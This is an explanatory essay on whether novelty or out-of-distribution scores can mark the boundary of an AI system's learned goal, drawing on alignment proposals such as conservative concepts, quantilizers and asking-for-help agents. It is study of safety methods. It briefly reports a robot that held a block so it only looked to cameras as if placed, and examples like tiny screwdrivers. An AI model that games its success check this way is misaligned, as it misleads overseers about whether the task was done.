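# Whether input-novelty scores can mark the boundary of a learned goal concept

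## What a novelty score measures and what a goal concept covers

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, which cannot cover everything it will later encounter. Engineers have therefore built detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. A driving system, for instance, might hand control back to a person when its camera picks up a kind of scene that was absent from its training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a related worry about goals. A system taught its goal through examples of success may come to count as success an outcome that resembles the examples in a few respects and is terrible in the rest. Such an outcome would presumably look unfamiliar too, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs seems a simple way to catch it. Whether it would work depends on how well the boundary around familiar inputs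 matches the boundary people would draw around acceptable outcomes.

### Scoring an input for novelty

A novelty score is a function s that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a single number, which is meant to be higher the less x resembles the training data. A threshold τ turns the number into a verdict: the detector flags x if s(x) > τ and otherwise accepts it as familiar. (Some papers, among them Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, run the scale the other way, with high scores for familiar inputs. Nothing hangs on the choice.) An input that really does come from a different distribution than the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Detectors differ mainly in what they compute the score from:

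- Classifier confidence: s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to class c. The score is high when no class gets a large share.
- Distance in feature space: s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c), where e(x) is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for x just before its final layer, μ_c is the average of those lists for class c, and Σ describes how they vary around the averages. The score is high when x lands far from every class.
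- Estimated density: s(x) = −log p(x), where p is a model of how thickly the training data cover each region of the input space. The score is high where the data are sparse.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the confidence score as a simple baseline. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a picture 97% for "dog", the picture scores 0.03, and if the classifier is split 55% to 45%, the picture scores 0.45. The distance score is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats as the standard example of its family. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary.

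In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe the usual practice of choosing a density threshold so that the accepted region holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. They also point out that infinitely many regions hold that share. With a bell curve, one could cut off both tails, one tail, or a thin slice from the middle. Cutting where the density is lowest is a natural choice, but fixing the share at 95% does not require it.

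The best possible score for telling OOD inputs from familiar ones is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of x among the OOD inputs divided by its density among the familiar ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The ratio depends only on these two densities, not on the system's task or how harmful a mistake would be.

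Researchers evaluate a detector by testing it on both familiar and OOD inputs. The most common metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more novel than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Another metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

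Suppose a detector gives twenty familiar photographs novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives five OOD photographs scores of 10.5, 15.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. If each OOD photograph is paired with each familiar one, the OOD photograph has the higher score in 10 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 83 of the 100 pairs. AUROC is therefore 83%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough grading scale, which they call debatable, would rate as good. To accept 95% of the familiar photographs, or nineteen of the twenty, the detector needs a threshold of 19. Three of the five OOD photographs score below that, so FPR95 is 60%, and a detector with a good AUROC still accepts most of the OOD photographs.

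FPR95 can mean two different things, depending on which inputs a paper counts as positives. The definition above follows *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which counts familiar inputs as positives. Paplhám and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, but it doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. At the threshold of 19, the example detector flags 5% of familiar photographs and 40% of OOD ones. If one photograph in a thousand is OOD, then in every thousand photographs the detector flags about fifty familiar ones and, on average, 0.4 OOD ones.

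### What a learned goal can cover

A goal concept is the set of outcomes that a system has learned to count as achieving its goal. The intended goal is the set of outcomes that the people who gave the goal would accept. *Conservative concept boundary*, an Arbital page by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how the two can differ, starting with a number-guessing game. Someone has a category in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit all seven answers but classify some other numbers differently.

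| Rule | Numbers covered | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | in | in | out |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | in | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | out | out | out |

A learner that picks the simplest rule will learn "all odd numbers" and then accept −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. The learning has not malfunctioned, because none of the seven answers depended on size, so the simplest rule leaves size out.

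Learned goals can fail in the same way. An early proposal for giving an AI good values was to train it on smiling faces as examples of what to bring about. The standard objection, a thought experiment repeated on Arbital, is that tiny molecular smiley faces might satisfy the learned concept just as well, and far more of them fit into the available matter. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives a less extreme example, in which a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might produce extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper to make. To explain the general mechanism, the paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimization will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about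 one of those others.

In Yudkowsky's burrito problem, for example, the task is to get an AI to make a real burrito that a person can safely eat. Suppose the AI has seen five burritos and five other things, none of which contained botulinum toxin. A simple rule that separates the two groups then needs no clause about poison. Adding a burrito that contains botulinum toxin, labelled as bad, might force such a clause, but perhaps only one about botulinum. The rule would still accept a burrito containing ricin, and if an example with ricin were added, it could still accept one containing the radioactive isotope iodine-131. Anyone who relies on bad examples therefore has to think of every way a burrito can be deadly.

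He suggests having the AI learn a conservative concept, one that is fairly simple and covers the positive examples and as little else as possible. The five good burritos happened not to be poisonous, and a narrow enough rule would exclude poisonous ones even if nobody had thought of poison. But a rule that allows only those five molecular configurations is too narrow, because it excludes any sixth burrito along with every toxin. In the number game, the conservative candidates are the two middle rows of the table. The definition gives no way to choose between them, because it does not specify how to weigh simplicity against narrowness. Taylor and colleagues want concepts that are neither as simple nor as small as possible, and they concede that they do not know whether "conservative concept" refers to a natural kind of thing.

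A commenter under the Arbital page tried to pin the idea down as an ordinary training loss, roughly

100(1 − λ)·FP + (1 − λ)·FN + λ·R,

where FP is the rate at which the classifier accepts bad cases, FN the rate at which it rejects good ones, R a penalty for complexity, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The factor of 100 makes wrongly accepting something a hundred times as costly as wrongly rejecting it. But a training loss can only count errors on labelled cases. With no poisoned burrito among them, accepting one costs the classifier nothing, however large the factor. Another comment in the thread makes the underlying point, that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so that the safer course is to stay very close to the positive examples.

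A novelty score seems to offer a way to stay close to examples, but the number game shows a problem. If each number's score is its distance from the nearest of the four positives, 9^999 gets an enormous score, as one would hope. But 4 and 14 each score 1, while 7 scores 2 and 9 scores 4, so any threshold loose enough to admit 7 also admits 4 and 14, which are already labelled no. (Measuring from all seven training numbers makes this worse, since 4 then scores 0.) If each number is instead described by its remainder after division by two, distance separates 4 from 7 perfectly, but 9^999 becomes indistinguishable from 3. Closeness is therefore defined only relative to a representation, meaning the numbers a system uses to describe an input, whether raw pixels or features that a network has learned.

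### The question, with four burritos

Here w is an outcome, such as a particular burrito on a particular plate, and X is everything that turns the outcome into an input, so that x = X(w). The notation comes from Le Lan and Dinh, for whom w might be an object and X the combined effect of lighting, camera position, lens and image sensor. In their account, anomaly detection tacitly assumes that being an outlier is a property of w, and that x matters only as information about w. Density scores do not satisfy this assumption, because re-encoding the inputs without losing information can change which of two outcomes counts as more unusual.

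Let G be the intended goal, a set of outcomes. The question is whether

s(X(w)) > τ if and only if w ∉ G,

or in words, whether the detector flags an input exactly when the outcome behind it lies outside the intended goal. It can fail in two ways. A false alarm flags an outcome inside G, and a miss lets through an outcome outside it.

| | Outcome inside G | Outcome outside G |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary burrito. No flag, correctly. | A poisoned burrito that looks ordinary. No flag: a miss. |
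| Novel input | A safe burrito under purple light. Flag: a false alarm. | A burrito visibly full of broken glass. Flag, correctly. |

Using novelty as the boundary assumes that nearly all cases fall into the top left and bottom right cells. The match cannot be exact. If a safe burrito and a poisoned one produce the same image, they get the same score, so the detector will be wrong about one of them at any threshold. Arbital makes this point about identical images and argues for drawing the boundary around the causes of the data instead of the data. Improving X can also help, since a chemical test can distinguish two burritos that look the same to a camera. It is still an open question how often the two sides of the equivalence differ, for which inputs and representations, and whether the resulting errors are acceptable.

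A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays a real case of this sort. Roboticists trained a robot to recognize success at putting a block into a slot, and then to produce something it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. No novelty detector was involved, but one that used the same camera images would have had the same problem telling the two positions apart. As the commenter remembers it, the roboticists fixed the problem by adding the robot's joint positions to the input, which changed X in the notation above.

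The learned goal concept is the set of outcomes that the agent counts as success. It differs from both G and the set of outcomes that look familiar. Errors on outcomes in the learned goal concept matter most in practice, because the agent mostly works towards those outcomes. The most dangerous outcome is therefore one that the agent counts as success and that looks familiar but lies outside G.

The table also resembles a distinction that *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) draws for classifiers between inputs that differ from the training data and inputs that the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes up this distinction and notes that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Model errors also differ from outcomes outside the goal, because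 a classifier that labels the poisoned burrito "burrito" is correct even though the poisoned burrito is outside the goal.

### Which differences matter

The purple light in the table is a nuisance feature, an input property that doesn't affect whether the outcome is acceptable, while poison is a relevant feature because it does. In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that data shift in many ways, only a few of which are relevant to the task. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) gives an example involving software that recognizes what people are doing on video. Someone knocks the camera over, rotating the picture. If the software then keeps reporting new activities while people do the same things as before, it has encountered what the paper calls a nuisance novelty.

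The literature on OOD detection mostly classifies changes with a different pair of terms, covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs from training, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes absent from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025) lists lighting, style and image quality as causes of covariate shift, and treats inputs that have undergone only covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes this as the mainstream view but allows exceptions. For medical images, or for a game-playing agent not designed to transfer to other environments, it can make sense to reject any input that departs from the training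 distribution in any way.

The line between the two kinds of shift depends on which rule we assume the system has learned. If a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles is shown a cat, the cat belongs to a new class if the categories are "dog" and "vehicle", but it is an unfamiliar example of an old class if they are "animal" and "vehicle". The training data fit both descriptions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran into this problem while building their test set, and removed such cases by redefining the training classes at the most general level that still kept them distinct.

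The distinction between covariate and semantic shift does not always match the distinction between nuisance and relevant features. The two match for lighting, a nuisance feature whose changes count as covariate shift. But semantic shift is relative to a list of classes, while relevance is relative to G, which is not in that list. Suppose a classifier sorts burritos from tacos and sandwiches. A burrito laced with ricin still belongs to the class "burrito", so by the standard definitions its arrival is covariate shift, which a robust classifier should tolerate. A quesadilla, absent from the training data, is semantic shift and should be flagged, even though a person who had asked for any safe lunch would be happy to eat it.

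## The case for using novelty as the boundary

A novelty detector would probably flag the harmless quesadilla and might well pass the burrito with ricin. Even so, there is a good argument for using novelty as the boundary. What a system learns from examples is reliable only near those examples, so its verdict of "acceptable" far from them deserves little trust. If the system stops there and asks a person, a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time, which is a much smaller harm than the deaths a miss could cause. Disastrous outcomes are also likely to be unusual in at least one respect, since the examples come from things that people have already lived with safely.

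Suppose asking a question does harm c, a disaster does harm D, and an outcome has probability p of being disastrous. On average, asking does less harm than going ahead if c < pD, so the system should ask whenever p > c/D. If a disaster is a million times as bad as a question, the system should ask about anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

With stakes this high, even a poor detector is worth having. Suppose that, like the detector in the photograph example, it flags 40% of disastrous outcomes and 5% of acceptable ones, and that one outcome in a thousand is disastrous. In every thousand outcomes, it triggers about fifty questions and prevents 0.4 disasters on average, so it is worth using if a disaster is worse than having to answer about 126 questions.

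The other 0.6 disasters still happen. A lower threshold would catch more of them if they looked slightly odd, but it would also lead to more questions. No threshold can separate two burritos that look the same, so the argument works only if disasters are unusual in the representation that the detector uses. A safe record can only show that disasters are rare. If 10,000 burritos come at random from one source and none is poisonous, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 burritos from that source are poisonous, but any poisonous ones could still look like the rest.

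### Who has proposed it, and how firmly

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors and now works in an office. It might use cleaning materials that are too harsh for an office, or try to wash a pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. The researchers want a system that often performs well on new data and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. They think it is probably important to predict when an input is too novel for the system to make good predictions.

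That is a fairly modest commitment, since they are concerned with unreliable predictions and do not propose novelty as the boundary of a goal. They also doubt that asking is always easy. There may be no time to ask, and when the output is complex it may be unclear what to ask. They add that people cannot check every action of an agent that explores by trial and error, so the agent has to judge well which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A car that stops on a motorway to ask about an odd-looking truck could cause a crash, which is much worse than a minute's delay. The value of c in the calculation above therefore depends on the situation, and it is sometimes close to D.

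Taylor and colleagues address goals more directly. In their screwdriver example, they want the system to make a fairly average screwdriver, and they explain that an ordinary classifier will not ensure this. A system that makes whatever the classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver will search among odd objects that hardly appear in the training data, so the training labels provide little information about them. They suggest that good anomaly detection would probably be a useful addition to several methods and could perhaps ease some of the remaining problems. They present it as one part of a conservative concept and do not claim that it would be enough.

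Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed building the caution into training. The training loss discussed earlier ignored unlabelled cases. Turner gives the classifier an extra answer, "unknown", and adds a penalty for volume:

L(f(x), y) + λ₁R(θ) + λ₂V̂.

L is the error of the classifier f on labelled examples, R penalizes complexity in its parameters θ, and V̂ grows with the share of all possible inputs that the classifier puts in a known class. In the number game, going from "odd numbers between 3 and 19" to "primes between 3 and 19" excludes 9 and 15, which lowers V̂, but needs a more complicated rule, which raises R. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine whether the smaller class justifies the added complexity. Yudkowsky's definition left that choice open, and here whoever sets the weights makes it.

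For simple classifiers the volume is easy to compute. If the input is one pixel with 256 levels of brightness, and a classifier labels levels up to 127 "dog" and higher levels "unknown", the "dog" region is exactly half the space. Colour images of 256 by 256 pixels have 256^196,608 possible inputs, so Turner suggests estimating the volume in a compressed representation that another network learns. He presented the method as an idea to try and reported no experiments. One difficulty is that the penalty is lower for a smaller region, whichever inputs the classifier excludes. A clause excluding ricin makes the rule more complicated and shrinks the region only slightly, so the loss may be lower without it.

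### Guarantees for an agent that asks for help

The idea has much stronger support in theory, for agents that learn by asking a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that acts for T steps in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. At each step the agent sees a state, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and may ask what the mentor would do. An ordinary learning algorithm suggests an action. The agent then searches its earlier questions for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is further than a threshold ε from the current one, the agent asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows the suggestion.

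They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor goes to zero as T grows, and that the share of steps on which it asks does too. So the agent becomes self-sufficient without having to try out the catastrophes first. The proof depends on an assumption they call local generalization:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, π(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby state s′ can therefore add only a little danger, at most in proportion to the distance between s and s′.

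The novelty boundary depends on a match between familiar and safe inputs, and much of that match comes from this assumption. Plaut and colleagues defend it with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a description that used only size would violate the assumption, and they reply that a better description would put the two spots far apart. They are right, but either the person writing that description must know that 3 mm matters or the system must learn it. The agent needs only exact distances between inputs under the description, not the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare having these distances to having a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which they call a major open problem.

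The agent may also have to ask for help very often. Ignoring constant factors, it asks on at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps, where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the state. Over a million steps, that bound is 3% for one number, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. These figures are for an agent that starts with no data, and an initial set of examples could improve them considerably. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), earlier work on the same problem, adds that a good measure of distance is not enough. If the mentor's behaviour can follow an arbitrarily complicated rule, any agent either needs excessive supervision or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

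*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a guarantee without measuring distance between states. The agent assigns a probability to each world model in a large collection. It selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, then picks the plan whose worst case under those models is best. It lets a mentor choose the action when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every plan could lead to zero reward.

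To see why this agent avoids new kinds of disaster, take any event E that has never happened. Imagine a copy of the true world in which everything is the same until E happens, after which reward is zero forever. While E has not happened, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true world, so the copy never loses belief relative to it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and the agent either avoids E or leaves the choice to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

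(1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world and c_E is the copy's initial weight relative to it. For example, if w(μ) is 1% and c_E is 0.001, getting the risk down to 1% takes a β of 99.99999%.

The novelty here is that of an event rather than an input, so a first poisoning can count as unprecedented even if the burrito looks ordinary. The theorem also covers catastrophes that nobody recognizes at the time or could have described beforehand. Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But the agent is an idealization that no computer could run except with very simple models, and the proof applies equally to harmless unprecedented events, such as the first burrito with mango in it.

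### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the screwdriver paper, had earlier tried to measure how far a system's products depart from normal ones. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015), she imagines a nanofactory that builds burritos atom by atom. Using unlimited computing power and files that give the exact arrangement of atoms in some good burritos, the system learns a distribution b over burritos, where b(x) is the probability of the arrangement x. If the system draws a burrito from b and prints it, that burrito should be about as safe as one made in the usual way.

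Trouble starts when the factory cannot print every burrito. The system could draw from b restricted to a feasible set F, but F might contain nothing except burritos full of hostile nanomachines. Those have a tiny probability under b, but not zero, so after the restriction the system is certain to print one. Taylor therefore scores the restricted distribution by −log₂ b(F), where b(F) is the chance that a natural burrito would have been feasible. If half of all natural burritos are feasible, the score is one bit, and if one in a million is, it is about 20 bits. For any output distribution f, she generalizes this to

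u = max over x of log₂( f(x)/b(x) ).

The two definitions agree, because restricting b to F multiplies the probability of every feasible burrito by 1/b(F).

The appeal of u is that it limits harm without anyone having to define harm. Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which may be any function that is never negative. By the definition of u, f(x) ≤ 2^u · b(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all burritos gives

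Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2^u · Σ b(x)c(x).

The expected cost under f is therefore at most 2^u times the expected cost under b. At 0 bits the two distributions are the same. The expected cost can be at most twice as high at 1 bit and 1,024 times as high at 10 bits. If one natural burrito in a million is poisonous, a system with 10 bits makes a poisonous one at most about 0.1% of the time.

Taking the maximum log ratio matters because an average can hide a rare but extreme deviation. Suppose a system draws from b 99.9% of the time and otherwise makes one particular poisonous burrito that has a probability of one in a trillion under b. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between distributions, averages the log ratio and gives about 0.03 bits, while the maximum is about 30 bits. A commenter on the post said that a maximum seems harder to game in general.

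The ratio f(x)/b(x) has the same form as p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the best possible score for telling OOD inputs from familiar ones. A limit on u therefore also limits what any detector could notice. If a detector flags one natural burrito in 10,000, it will flag at most about 10% of the burritos from a system with 10 bits. (Plaut and colleagues use the same kind of limit for the world their agent meets. In one version of their result, no set of states may come up more than 1/σ times as often as under a fixed baseline, so 1/σ does the work of 2^u.)

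The reverse does not hold, which matters for anyone hoping to get the guarantee from a novelty score. A system that always makes the same burrito x has f(x) = 1, so u is −log₂ b(x), the density score of x. Any exact arrangement of atoms is astronomically improbable, so u is enormous even if x is a normal burrito. To keep u low, a system has to leave almost everything to chance. Requiring each burrito to have a low density score would not work either. A reader suggested something close to this, and the reply was that the most probable individual burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, since most of the information in a burrito is in the random motion of its atoms.

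How reassuring the bound is also depends on the natural poisoning rate it multiplies. After 10,000 safe burritos, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 natural burritos are poisonous. At 10 bits, the bound multiplies that rate by 1,024, which allows a poisoning rate of up to 31%. Getting the bound below one in a million would require a natural rate below one in a billion. Establishing that by counting would take about three billion safe burritos. People have other reasons to think that burritos are safe, but those come from knowing how kitchens and poisons work.

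The guarantee also assumes that b covers full physical configurations, which contain far more information than a sensor supplies. Suppose again that one natural burrito in a million is poisonous, and that poisonous ones look exactly like the rest. A system that makes only poisonous burritos can still produce images with exactly the natural distribution. It then has 0 bits of unnaturalness measured on images and about 20 measured on configurations, and only the second figure reflects the millionfold increase in poisonings. Limiting unnaturalness measured on images therefore protects people only from harms that depend only on the image.

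Taylor herself raised several problems, including paralysis. Any new way of making burritos will produce burritos that were improbable under the old ways, and most of the differences are harmless. If one natural burrito in a million contains mango, a system that always adds mango scores about 20 bits, the same as a system that always adds poison. She saw no clear solution, because a solution would need a way to decide which deviations are safe. That would require much of the knowledge the novelty boundary was supposed to replace.

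Making many burritos creates another problem. If each one is an independent draw from f, the bits add up, so a thousand burritos with 0.1 bits each have 100 bits together. The bound still holds for harm that each burrito does separately, but it doesn't usefully protect against harm that depends on the whole batch. For example, Taylor says a large batch could reveal most of f, which might itself contain a dangerous message. She suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses f may be. She also worries about remote consequences. A single burrito could conceivably change the course of history, for better or worse, and one bit is enough to discard the half of burritos with good long-run effects.

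Choosing b raises a related difficulty, which also appears in Taylor's later proposal for a quantilizer. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions under some baseline distribution. Its score is about 6.6 bits, so its expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's. Taylor and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a baseline for which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is also likely to accomplish the task.

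### The radioactive burrito

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, looks at what happens when the examples share a feature that nobody cares about. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain, and all the example burritos come from that period. The system learns that burritos have high carbon-14. By the time it starts work the excess has faded, so no burrito that it can make fits b, and the unnaturalness of the feasible set is infinite. (Under Taylor's version of b it would be finite but huge, since b never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero.)

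The natural response is to give the system more options. Suppose the example burritos came in tin foil, and bits of foil sometimes ended up in the food, so b tolerates some metal. The system can now fill a burrito with nanomachines that filter out some of its ordinary carbon-12, which restores the expected share of carbon-14. The feasible set is now less unnatural by Taylor's measure because it includes these burritos. Armstrong thinks the problem is general, since ordinary cooking will not reproduce a bias in the examples but enough clever engineering might.

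Taylor objected in the comments that natural burritos contain no nanomachines, so burritos with nanomachines should be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed that they would be "pretty unnatural", but replied that b does not rule them out, because some examples contained metal and others did not. All the examples had the same radioactivity, so b does rule out normal burritos. He added, "Maybe I should have chosen a better example."

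Suppose b gives all burritos with normal carbon-14 a combined probability of 2^−100, and nanomachine burritos with the expected carbon-14 a probability of 2^−60. The score is 100 bits when only normal burritos are available, and about 60 when both kinds are. With a limit of 10 bits, the system makes nothing in either case. Taylor's objection and her theorem therefore both hold, since a bound of 2^60 times the natural cost is too loose to guarantee anything. But the example does not show a dangerous burrito getting past a strict limit.

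Armstrong's point about the ordering still holds. Adding options to the feasible set can never raise the score of b restricted to that set, however dangerous the new options are. With both kinds available, the restricted distribution favours the nanomachine burrito by about a trillion to one. If the system rejects every way of making lunch, people will be tempted to relax the limit until something passes, and the nanomachine burrito will pass first.

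Taylor and colleagues give a more ordinary example of this in the screwdriver paper. They note that a system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them, so it might be unable to match the exact shades of paint on its example screwdrivers. A novelty limit strict enough to detect the difference in shade would exclude every screwdriver the system could make, although nobody cares about the shade. Leaving paint out of the representation solves this, but the limit then can't exclude lead paint, which is a problem if that is the only paint the system can get.

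## The case that novelty scores answer a different question

A detector cannot flag a difference it has no information about, however low its threshold. Li and colleagues argue that most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors have this problem, because their scores come from a classifier trained only on familiar inputs. Such a score measures either how far an input's features lie from familiar ones or how unsure the classifier is between the known labels, not whether the input comes from a different distribution.

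They think it is misconceived to detect OOD inputs with a classifier trained only to tell its own classes apart, and that a better formula would not help. A classifier that only has to tell trucks from cars learns whatever separates trucks from cars. A dog may share some of the features the classifier uses to recognize trucks, and training gave the classifier no reason to learn any others.

### Features the classifier never needed

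To demonstrate the problem, they trained a small image network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. Then they showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could perform its task without features that separate dogs from cats, just as the burrito classifier could perform its task without a clause about poison.

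Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The OOD inputs came from three other collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects from unseen classes), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each combination of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of familiar and OOD images labelled as such. Real detectors don't have those labels. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections, and they call its remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. If OOD inputs surrounded the familiar ones, no linear classifier could separate them, but a distance score could. Still, the oracle's failure even with labels suggests that the features contain little usable information about the difference.

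Often the features contain the information needed to distinguish OOD images from familiar ones, but the detector cannot use it. Li and colleagues found the directions in feature space that best separated the two groups and computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

A calculation shows how irrelevant features can make OOD inputs much harder to detect. Suppose a network computes 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ only in one feature, which is higher by 3 on average. Ranking inputs by that feature gives an AUROC of about 98%. The Mahalanobis distance instead ranks inputs by the sum of the squared deviations of all 1,000 features. This sum averages 1,000 for familiar inputs and 1,009 for OOD ones, but its standard deviation is about 45, so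 AUROC drops to about 56%.

Choosing the right directions requires knowing what the OOD inputs will be. For one network, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made that dataset easier to detect but made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect. The poisons raised the same difficulty, since the system did not learn about ricin from an example with botulinum.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap across 19 settings with text, scanned documents and photographs. A classifier trained on labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and detectors fitted only on familiar data usually did worse. The difference was negligible when the OOD inputs were very unlike the familiar ones, between 2 and 10 points in most of the harder settings, and 29 points in the hardest. Balachandran also proved that if OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by a fixed shift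 in the features, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score depends only on the shift's length, measured relative to the features' normal variation, and not on its direction. The score therefore detects a harmless shift and a disastrous one of the same length equally well.

The same work gives a reason to check bad results before believing them. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on office memos, far worse than guessing. The benchmark counted memos as out-of-distribution although the model had trained on them, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, AUROC was 91.1%.

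The features a network learns also depend on the task it was trained for. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compares networks trained on four different tasks with fetal ultrasound images. When the new images differed strongly in quality, the network trained to identify the scanner was much better at separating them from familiar ones, although a hospital would normally use the network trained for the main diagnostic task.

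### Uncertainty about labels

Confidence scores use the same features, so they have these problems and others. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled them as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Low confidence on familiar images is also common. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the confidence of a classifier trained on ImageNet is rightly low when it has to name one. Confidence separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 60%. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two thirds of the OOD ones, averaged over 14 networks and the three OOD collections.

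They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. At the usual threshold, the confidence score accepted about 95% of the new pairs. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the task and the possible answers were the same as in training, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly. Someone who wants correct answers might want the detector to accept the pairs that the model judged correctly.

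### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues tried the usual remedies, including outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of extra images. This helped with most kinds of new objects, but not with handwritten digits, which were very different from the extra images. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that were photographed or processed differently. Adding a class for "anything else" had a similar weakness. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things, put bottles and cans in the extra class but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

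Ensembles, and Bayesian methods generally, measure how much several plausible versions of a model disagree. With more familiar data, fewer versions remain plausible and the disagreement shrinks, although there are as many OOD inputs in the world as before. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection did get worse as the training set grew. (The argument assumes that the data eventually single out one version, which need not happen if different rules fit them equally well.)

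Scale helped more, because larger networks with broader training had more of the features needed to tell OOD inputs apart, but progress was slow. Even with the largest network, a vision model trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%, and the best practical detector did worse. Combining feature and confidence scores helped on some collections but not on others.

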